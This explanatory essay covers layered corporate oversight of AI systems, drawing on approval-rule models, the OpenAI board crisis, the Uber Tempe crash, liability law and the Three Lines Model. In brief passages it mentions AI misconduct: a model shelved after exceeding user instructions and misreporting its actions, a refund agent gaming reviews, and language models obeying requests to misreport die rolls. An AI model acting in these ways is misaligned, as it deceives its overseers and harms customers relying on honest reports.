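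Directors who can't judge a proposal can still demand evidence before they approve it. In the basic model they always approve, but only because even a poor proposal is no worse for them than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that when some options would do harm, directors can withhold approval until they receive verifiable evidence that rules those options out. The developer's directors may know nothing about filters, but they can first require an outside team to spend two weeks trying to get past this one. NASA's managers did the opposite before the Challenger launch, when they left the engineers to prove that the seals would fail.

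Directors can't count on executives to volunteer such evidence. In the model, a subordinate shares early information only if they expect to benefit more from a better-informed superior than from keeping control. With the figures above, executives would share it only if the board's favourite option gave them more than 90% of the benefit of their own. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch would probably get less than that, so the board needs sources that don't report to that executive.

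### How many layers should have to approve?

Even well-informed people make mistakes, and the approval rule determines which mistakes get through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compared two ways to combine fallible judgements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough. That paper looked at pairs of decision-makers. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to any number of decision-makers, and to committees that require a minimum number of votes.

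Suppose the operational team, the oversight function and the board each approve a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, and judge independently. If all three must approve, the probabilities are:

safe system: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

unsafe system: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

If any one of them can approve, a system fails only when all three reject it:

safe system: 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.999

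unsafe system: 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.488

| Rule | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One layer decides alone | 90% | 20% |
| All three must approve | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three must approve | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Any one may approve | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| Either all three or any one, when all rely on the same evidence and always agree | 90% | 20% |

No rule is best for every system. Requiring unanimity instead of a two-thirds vote blocks nearly all the unsafe systems that would otherwise get through, but it also rejects about a quarter of the safe ones. If one system in ten is unsafe, unanimity is the better rule only when the harm from an unsafe release is more than about 23 times the benefit of a safe one. A faulty update to the refund agent might not do that much harm, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do far more. Even then,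 a company that counted only its own losses might choose too lenient a rule.

Approval also takes time. Sah and Stiglitz assume that a longer chain of reviews makes delay more costly. If each layer takes two weeks, three reviews take six weeks in sequence but two weeks if they run at the same time. The extra four weeks would cost about $510 million at the $128 million a week estimated above for a delay at Anthropic.

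Reviewing in sequence saves work because a system that fails the first review never reaches the second. But when nine systems in ten are safe, the average falls only from 3 reviews per system to about 2.6. Simultaneous reviews make more sense for an expensive model. They also prevent reviewers from seeing that their colleagues have already approved the system.

### The value of independent evidence

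Three approvals add nothing to one if all three layers read the same misleading summary. Partial dependence also greatly weakens the check. Suppose the layers judge independently half the time, and otherwise follow the same summary and agree. Requiring unanimity then approves 10.4% of unsafe systems, compared with 0.8% if the layers were always independent. Requiring approval from only two of three independent layers would approve no more unsafe systems than this, and would approve 97% of safe systems instead of 81%.

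The developer can therefore gain more from giving each layer its own evidence than from adding a fourth. The product team could run its usual tests, the risk staff could attack the filter with methods the product team hasn't seen, and a board committee could question an outside evaluator without executives in the room. Each group should write down its view before hearing the others.

Sah and Stiglitz treat each person's error rate as fixed, but a reviewer who knows that two others will check may look less carefully. If that raised each layer's chance of approving an unsafe system from 0.2 to 0.5, requiring all three to approve would let through 12.5% of unsafe systems. Planting known faults in the material each layer reviews would show whether this was happening.

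### Who may stop, and who may restart?

A common rule lets anyone stop a system but only a higher layer restart it. If any of the three layers can stop a system, it keeps running only when all three agree that it should. With the same figures, they would stop 99.2% of unsafe systems and 27.1% of safe ones. A false alarm rate that high is tolerable only if someone can quickly restart the safe systems.

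The restart decision can undo most of the layers' protection. Suppose one executive reviews every stop and errs at the same rates as the layers, restarting 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. The company would then run 97.3% of safe systems and 20.6% of unsafe ones. Even with three layers of review, that is a slightly higher share of unsafe systems than if the executive had decided alone from the start.

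A strict condition for restarting avoids this. If new evidence reduced the chance of wrongly restarting an unsafe system to 2%, the company would run only 2.8% of unsafe systems. Sharma therefore asks companies to specify what must change before a restart, as well as who can order a pause and what evidence triggers it. For the refund agent, engineers might have to find the cause, fix it and rerun the complaints the agent handled wrongly. For the developer's filter, a new team might have to try to get past it and fail. A company should not restart a system just because an executive says they have read the objections.

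When a higher layer decides whether to restart a system, it usually knows less about the system than the people below it, so Aghion and Tirole's argument implies that it may simply approve their request. A written condition for restarting gives the higher layer something to check the request against.

### Overrides, deadlines and dissent

A chief executive will sometimes have good reason to proceed against the safety staff's advice. Recording the executive's name and reasons beforehand, as Sharma proposes, makes the executive commit to an explanation before anyone knows the outcome, though it does not prevent a bad override. A useful record would also state what the dispute was about. If the executive writes that one attack in twenty gets past the filter and explains why the model should be released anyway, the decision is easier to judge later than if the record says only "I considered all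 views."

The board should also review the overrides together. A single override may be sensible, but if a chief executive overrides the safety staff in eight disputes out of ten, either their advice is poor or the chief executive has little interest in it. An override that halts a system needs less paperwork, since the company can usually reverse the halt.

Time limits keep disputes from stalling, but the limits add up. If each of three layers can take a day to answer, a dispute can last three days, which is longer than the EU code allows for reporting the most urgent incidents. Urgent cases therefore need a faster process, such as a call that includes all three layers.

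A time limit also needs a default for when nobody responds. If silence counted as approval, an executive could get a release through by raising it on a Friday night. Continuing the pause lets an opponent block the release by not answering, but this is easier to fix, because the case can move up automatically when the time runs out, with the name of the person who failed to respond. The board has no one above it to escalate to, so it should appoint a director who can decide between meetings, and a deputy.

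A direct route to the board helps when an executive has a reason to keep a problem from the directors, such as favouring a release that staff object to. But a board that receives every complaint will have less time for each and may miss the serious ones. It could reserve the route for possible breaches of its own prohibitions and for disputes in which an executive has overridden the oversight function. Staff who use it should attach test results or logs that the directors can have someone else check.

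Employees also need to be able to speak up without losing money. In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees called for changes at AI companies, including an anonymous process for raising safety concerns, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald. OpenAI said it already had channels for concerns, including an anonymous hotline. But it had also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity under these agreements and would drop the clause.

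Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who advised the group, pointed out that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity. An employee who thinks a lawful release is reckless may have only the company's own rules to rely on.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive, November 2023

Sharma offers three tests of whether a pause would survive commercial pressure. Someone must have the authority to order it, the company must have the money to sustain it, and bypassing it must have consequences. To test whether the company has the money, Sharma proposes a stress test that estimates the cost of a 90-day delay, including computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effects on cash, forecasts to investors and staff pay. Sharma does not recommend 90 days as the length of an actual pause.

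OpenAI's board had ample authority in 2023, and on November 17 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

Several of the people involved later testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to board oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman rejected the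 testimony depicting him as dishonest.

Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board had real doubts about trusting what Altman said, according to the Piedmont Exedra. The directors could dismiss Altman but depended on him for much of what they knew, which is the gap that Aghion and Tirole describe. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman told some people one thing and others the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. If so, directors could have learned a lot by regularly asking several executives the same question separately.

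The accounts conflict on why the board dismissed Altman as well as on whether he was honest. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust prompted the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. But trust and safety are hard to separate, because directors who can't trust reports about a model can't judge whether it is safe. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a version of the company's main model, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a governance expert they paid to testify, said that if this were true, no board could accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

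The trial did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The jury sided with the company, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

A direct route to the board would not have been enough. Sutskever sat on the board and still thought about his concerns for roughly a year before acting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A detailed written explanation might have helped more. It might not have persuaded employees, but it would have given them more to consider than the general public accusation, which they had to weigh against their own experience of Altman and their fears for the company. McCauley said directors had heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, were telling staff there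 had been "an evil coup".

OpenAI's board failed most clearly on Sharma's second test, if that test covers people as well as money. Sutskever said he signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, subordinates don't need the option to quit, because no decision leaves them worse off than doing nothing. At OpenAI, the prospect of losing the staff mattered more than the board's legal powers. Before dismissing a chief executive, a board needs an interim leader whom senior staff will accept, enough cash to operate if investors withhold funding, and a plan for explaining the decision within hours.

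The directors who had acted bore most of the consequences. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience. Directors elsewhere could reasonably conclude that they will lose their seats if they challenge a popular chief executive. If Altman's account is right, though, his return corrected a mistake, and rules that made a dismissal harder to reverse would have made the outcome worse.

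Dismissal was also a drastic way to settle a dispute about oversight. Directors are likely to save it for extreme cases and tolerate smaller problems. The power to halt a single release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has, is easier to use because stopping one product need not threaten the whole company. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a planned release after tests found that the model could exceed a user's instructions and misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

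### GPT-4 in India

An earlier dispute involved OpenAI and Microsoft, which had set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. It did not at first disclose the test, Semafor reported in February 2023.

Kokotajlo, whose account was second-hand, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval for the test. He said the board then learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

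Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation. The investigation also found that the test had bypassed the joint board and that OpenAI had advised against it. McCauley, then an OpenAI director, reportedly heard about the test only informally. It remains unclear how much OpenAI's leaders knew, and when.

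If these reports are right, the companies disagreed about who could decide, and Microsoft settled this by going ahead. A safety board can refuse only what someone submits to it, so a technical control would have been stronger than the promise to ask for the board's approval. For example, the system that connects a model to the public could reject any version without a recorded approval, and the board could control that record.

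Starting without approval also makes a later refusal less likely. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement called contingent delegation, in which a subordinate may begin without permission and a superior may step in later, at a cost. Suppose a safety board expects a test to cause $5 million in harm. If cancelling it beforehand would cost $1 million, the board would cancel. If stopping it halfway would cost $8 million, because the company would have to withdraw a product people were already using, the board would let it continue, even though it still expected the same harm.

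That makes Sharma's third test especially important for a joint board. Sharma wants any bypass reported promptly to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct it and clear consequences for whoever authorised it. Companies that buy AI should also negotiate notice when promised protections change, and a way out of the contract where feasible. OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed in advance that an unapproved test would end immediately and that the company that ran it would bear the cost. The safety board would then have had a response ready when the reports about Bing arrived.

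## Who answers for the harm when an AI agent goes wrong?

Two companies can agree in advance which of them will pay for an unapproved test, but the people an AI system harms usually haven't agreed to anything. They may want money, an explanation, a safer system or punishment for whoever was at fault, and different people may have to provide each of these. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company settled with her family, but only the employee in the driver's seat faced criminal charges.

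### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to something else. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing.

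The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

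Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The agency also found that Uber's poor safety management contributed to the crash. The group had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. It also cited Arizona's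 weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 they charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

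Her plea is consistent with the NTSB's findings about Uber. The criminal case concerned whether she had broken the law, while the NTSB looked for ways to prevent another crash and does not assign fault. US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a family suing over the same failings would have to prove them again.

### Many hands

Uber's engineers, managers and operators all contributed to Herzberg's death, an example of what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging each person by what they caused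 and whether they could have acted differently.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses that people in organisations offer, including that somebody else would have done the same thing. Suppose three Uber executives voted on whether to have one operator in each car, two votes were enough, and all three voted yes. Each could truthfully say that their vote made no difference. But if that excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible for a decision that all three made. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other acts that were enough to produce the result.

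Another excuse is ignorance. In Thompson's view, an executive who didn't foresee a particular employee's mistake is still at fault if they should have known that such mistakes were likely. Uber's managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the year before the crash, so they had good reason to expect more violations.

People also say they had no choice. Thompson takes this to mean that they did not choose their options, and asks which options they had. Uber's engineers could have said that the conflicting radars forced them to switch off Volvo's braking system. But after the crash they changed the frequency of their own radars and left Volvo's system on, so they probably had a better option before it.

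Thompson concedes that even a careful search may find only individual faults that seem small beside the harm. Failing to watch some recordings, for example, is a minor lapse compared with a death. Thompson suggests giving named people responsibility for finding and correcting weaknesses in the organisation itself. If they neglect that job, it is fair to hold them responsible for the neglect, even if many others contributed to the accident. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best often rely on friends inside it. After the crash, Uber set up a safety department separate from its development and testing teams.

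Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle when people act together. The Tempe case supports them. The NTSB could identify what Uber had failed to do, and someone with access to the company's records could probably have found out who made each decision. The agency said that the company had moved to a single operator, but did not name the manager responsible. Leaving individuals unnamed may encourage witnesses to speak freely, but it also has a drawback. Thompson criticises the September 11 commission for refusing to judge individuals, because this leaves future decision-makers with a poorer guide.

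### The responsibility gap

In the problem Thompson describes, too many people share responsibility. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what some machines do.

Matthias argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. For ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who is responsible. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the candle's owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. It must also make mistakes to learn, and it may act too quickly for anyone to supervise. Matthias concludes that neither party has enough control to be blamed fairly.

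One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had adjusted itself to the building. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so moral practice and the law must address the gap in responsibility.

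The main weakness of the argument is that people can often predict a kind of mistake without predicting the particular one. Matthias partly accepts this, conceding in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the elevator without adequate warnings. Few people would have guessed that a refund agent would start granting refunds to get good reviews, as in Amla's story. But any retailer can foresee that an agent will sometimes grant refunds for bad reasons, and can limit how much it pays out.

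Matthias also discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, although one can exist without the other. Courts often make employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and insurance can cover accidents that are nobody's fault. A victim may therefore receive compensation even when it would be unfair to blame anyone.

Nobody may be to blame if everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still failed in a way nobody could have imagined. Such cases are probably rare, and each one makes the next easier to foresee. The Tempe crash was foreseeable. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software could not predict that a pedestrian would do this. Nobody could have predicted exactly how the software would misclassify Herzberg,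 but Uber put a person in the car because it expected the software to fail sometimes.

### Moral crumple zones

A person who had limited control over an automated system may end up taking the blame for everyone else when it fails. Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the blame they take protects the technology's reputation, much as the part of a car that crumples in a crash protects its occupants.

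Elish finds the pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with its filters. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be found at fault.

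The Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s do not fit this pattern. The radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. The concept also concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, though Elish thinks these perceptions can influence the law.

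Elish discussed the Tempe crash before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and questioned whether it was reasonable to give anyone Vasquez's job. People are bad at watching a machine that usually works and then taking over in an emergency. Tempe's police chief had said within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault.

The concept fits Vasquez only in part, because she deserves some of the blame. She had a clear view of the road, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last curve could have stopped in time. Uber's rules also prohibited using a phone while driving. But the criminal case left out Uber's share of the blame. Uber had put her alone in a job that makes attention drift, and it had the means to notice when hers did.

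Holding operators responsible gives those tempted to watch television a reason to pay attention, but the threat of punishment does less for those already trying to concentrate after hours of uneventful monitoring. The retailer's refund supervisors are in a similar position. Before blaming one for a mistaken approval, the retailer should check what the supervisor could see, how long they had to look, and whether they had the authority to refuse.

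### What the organisation owes to outsiders

Someone harmed by a company's agent usually has a claim against the company, however it divides responsibility internally. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small, clear example. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the website said they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

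Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. A tribunal in British Columbia took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

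Moffatt had to show that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and that the wrong answer had caused a loss, so the decision does not make companies liable for every mistake. It also came from a small-claims tribunal, and other courts don't have to follow it. Small claims give companies a weak incentive to improve. If 100 passengers had each lost as much as Moffatt and only one had sued, the airline would have paid about C$650 for C$65,000 of harm.

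Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen candidates, discriminated against him because of his age, race and disability. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, but they suggest that vendors as well as their customers may face lawsuits.

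### When directors and officers are liable

After a company pays for harm, its shareholders may try to recover the money from the people who ran it. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts' decisions matter most on this question.

In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company's illegal payments to doctors, a Delaware court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important problems to their attention. The state's supreme court confirmed in 2006 that directors can breach their duty by making no such effort or by consciously ignoring the warnings they receive. Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Bad faith roughly means that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

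*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim could survive a motion to dismiss. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria in the company's plants, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to an ice cream company. In 2021, a lower court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes, partly because the directors had allegedly treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a safety warning. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case. No court ruled in either case that the directors had breached their duty.

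In January 2023, a Delaware court ruled that officers, the senior executives below the board, have a similar duty. Shareholders in the case had accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Officers must gather information and report serious warnings upwards, but usually only for the part of the company they run. A chief information security officer who learned that an agent was leaking customers' data could therefore breach this duty by deliberately keeping quiet.

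The McDonald's case also shows why such claims usually fail. About five weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings. It also dismissed the claim against the former officer, because that claim belonged to the company and the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide fairly whether to bring it.

Shareholders also have to set out detailed evidence of bad faith before they can question witnesses. They often get it by demanding the company's internal records, but a 2025 change to Delaware law generally limits them to formal documents such as board minutes. Courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk when the company has broken no law. In 2022, a court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to break into its customers' systems, even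 though the board had allegedly heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years.

No Delaware court appears to have ruled yet on whether directors breached this duty by failing to supervise an AI system. The strongest claim would probably involve a company whose main business is AI and a legal duty that its directors ignored. For example, if the directors of a frontier developer knew that it was not following the safety framework California requires, and did nothing, shareholders would have a better case than SolarWinds' shareholders did. A retailer's directors would be safer if they had received regular reports and misjudged them, because a mistake of that kind would be hard to portray as bad faith.

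### Vague goals and dishonesty

Some harm begins when someone at the top sets a goal without saying how to achieve it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used a series of experiments to study how this affects honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and the most dishonest report earned 60.

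In the first experiment, 597 people were randomly assigned to one of four ways of reporting the rolls. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine report for them. The second group told the machine what to report for each possible roll. The third chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples to train it. The fourth set the machine's goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

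| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Gave the machine exact rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. The researchers suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to give an explicit instruction to lie, such as telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a one.

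The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who moved it a single notch counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported and when they changed the labels on the dial.

The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

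When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well.

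Members of the public playing for a few cents may behave differently from directors, who have larger sums at stake and colleagues watching them. But like the people with the dial, a board often sets goals and leaves others to choose the means. Suppose the retailer's board asks for refund costs to fall by a fifth, without telling anyone to cheat customers. A human clerk under pressure to refuse valid claims might object, and the complaint might reach the board, whereas an agent might refuse the claims without objecting.

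The board should therefore name the methods it rules out when it sets the target. A target such as "Cut refund costs by a fifth without refusing any refund the law requires" gives the oversight function a specific ban to put into the agent's instructions and test. Naming the banned methods also makes it harder for directors to plead ignorance later. Thompson rejects deliberate ignorance as an excuse, but a Delaware court would want evidence of bad faith, and a vague target provides little.

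### One loss, three versions

Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refuses refunds for faulty goods to 6,000 customers over six weeks. The law entitles them to an average of $150 each, so they lose $900,000. The retailer owes them that money whatever caused the mistake, and may face penalties too. Inside the company, who should answer for the mistake depends on what caused it.

The board may have set the limit too high, perhaps by letting the agent refuse claims of up to $500 without human review when $50 would have been wiser. The staff followed the limit, so the directors should explain it to shareholders. The directors' share of the blame depends on what they knew. If management's proposal understated the agent's error rate, much of the blame belongs to whoever prepared it. The directors would probably not be personally liable for an honest, informed decision that turned out badly. Their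 risk of liability would be much greater if the minutes showed that they expected the agent to refuse refunds illegally and approved it to save money.

The board may instead have chosen the right limit, and the oversight function may have written it into a faulty rule. The board wanted a person to review every refusal above $50, but the written rule applied to single items. If a customer returned four faulty items worth $150 in total, none above $50, no reviewer would see the refusal. The officer who wrote the rule should answer for the error, and so should the council if it approved the wording without asking for a test on an order with several items. An honest drafting mistake is unlikely to make the officer personally liable, though it could affect their pay or job. The engineers deserve less blame unless they noticed the problem, and the supervisors should not be blamed for claims that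 the system never showed them. At a British bank, the Senior Managers regime would already have made a named executive responsible for this area, but the retailer has to decide for itself who is responsible.

In the third version, the limit and the rule are both right, but a software update stops refusals from reaching the reviewers. On the third day, a supervisor tells the head of customer service that the queue is empty. Refund costs are falling, which will increase the head's bonus, so the head leaves the agent running. If the losses are spread evenly, customers have lost about $64,000 by then and lose another $836,000 afterwards.

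The head of customer service knew about the problem, had the authority to withdraw the agent and had a personal reason not to. If the head is an officer of a Delaware company, shareholders could argue that he or she deliberately failed to act on a warning or report it. If the warning reached the board and the directors also did nothing for five weeks, shareholders could make the same argument against them. A supervisor who had the right to stop the agent would have to explain why they didn't, though fear of the head of customer service might be a good explanation. Proving any of this would depend on the supervisor's report, so the retailer should keep such reports where the head of customer service can't delete them.

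## Do the layers work, and who checks them?

The retailer can usually work out which layer failed after a loss, but finding a weak layer beforehand is harder. A year without a serious loss may mean that the controls work, or only that nothing has tested them. Few researchers have measured whether layered oversight reduces risk, so much of the evidence comes from people who examine a company's controls and from incidents those controls failed to prevent.

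### The case for three lines at AI developers

In 2023, the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that AI developers should adopt the Three Lines Model. In his proposal, research and product leaders and the executives above them would form the first line, and risk, legal and compliance staff would form the second. The large technology companies already seemed to have internal auditors for the third, though they often neglected AI's risks to society. The smaller research labs usually had no internal auditors.

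One reason to adopt the model is that some risks can end up with no team responsible for them. A developer's safety team might test models before release while its security team protects them from theft, and each might assume that the other watches what employees do with unreleased models. Naming an owner for every risk would expose that gap. Schuett acknowledged that there was no public data on how many AI incidents such gaps had caused.

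Schuett put more weight on the auditors' ability to find practices that look good on paper but fail in use. The auditors would also give part-time directors a source of information inside the company that is independent of the executives. Schuett was less convinced by other supposed benefits, such as cheaper borrowing and easier hiring.

### The criticism from banking

The Three Lines Model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto identified four weaknesses behind the model's past failures. Staff in the first line often had more to gain from taking risks than from reducing them. The second line worked so closely with these staff that it could adopt their attitudes, and it often lacked the expertise to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depended on the individual auditors.

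Another criticism is that having several lines makes it unclear who owns a risk. Davies and Zhivitskaya summarised it in 2018 as "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A banker might approve a doubtful loan because the risk department will look at it, while the risk department assumes that the banker knows the customer. Directors who see three checks on the organisation chart may feel safer than they would with one, even though nobody has looked at the loan carefully. The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it.

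Some critics want more lines, and one proposal adds a fourth, made up of external auditors and government supervisors who work closely with internal audit. This would help if the new line had its own evidence, but it could also make the blurring worse.

Schuett replies that these faults come from how companies apply the model, and that companies can correct them. For example, a bank can stop paying bonuses for risky loans or have its auditors report directly to the board. This advice is reasonable, but the model is hard to test if every failure counts as poor application. Specific features are easier to test, for example by checking whether units that auditors visit have fewer serious incidents than similar units they don't visit.

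Surveys mostly show how widely the model is used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the IIA's version. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had adopted the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions. The respondents belong to the profession that promotes the model, and its widespread use may reflect regulators' expectations more than the model's results.

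A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany came closer to measuring effectiveness. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But perceived risk can fall without any change in real risk, and companies don't choose at random which units to audit. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the whole model reduces risk.

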